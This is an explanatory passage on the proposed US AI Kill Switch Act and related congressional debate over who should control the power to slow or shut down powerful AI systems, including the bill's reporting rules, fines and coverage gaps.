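The most advanced of several proposals in Congress is a "kill switch", although an attempt to fast-track a related bill failed in the Senate on 16 September, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Developers would report incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying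 an emergency order. The bill was still in committee at the end of November.

Lawmakers disagree about who should control a kill switch. Senator John Kennedy says in FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) that he wants the companies to control it. Representative Brett Guthrie, quoted in MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*, supports a kill switch but opposes a general slowdown because China would not stop. Charlotte Wilson, a security executive, told ITPro that AI now runs on phones, laptops and networks everywhere, and that somebody would have to find every copy before shutting it down. Her objection is serious for models that anyone can download, but much weaker for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, as the July research model did.

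Lieu and his co-sponsor introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill would probably not have covered that breach. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. It also covers only systems that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so it might not cover a new model during its first months on sale, when the developer has the least experience of how the model behaves.
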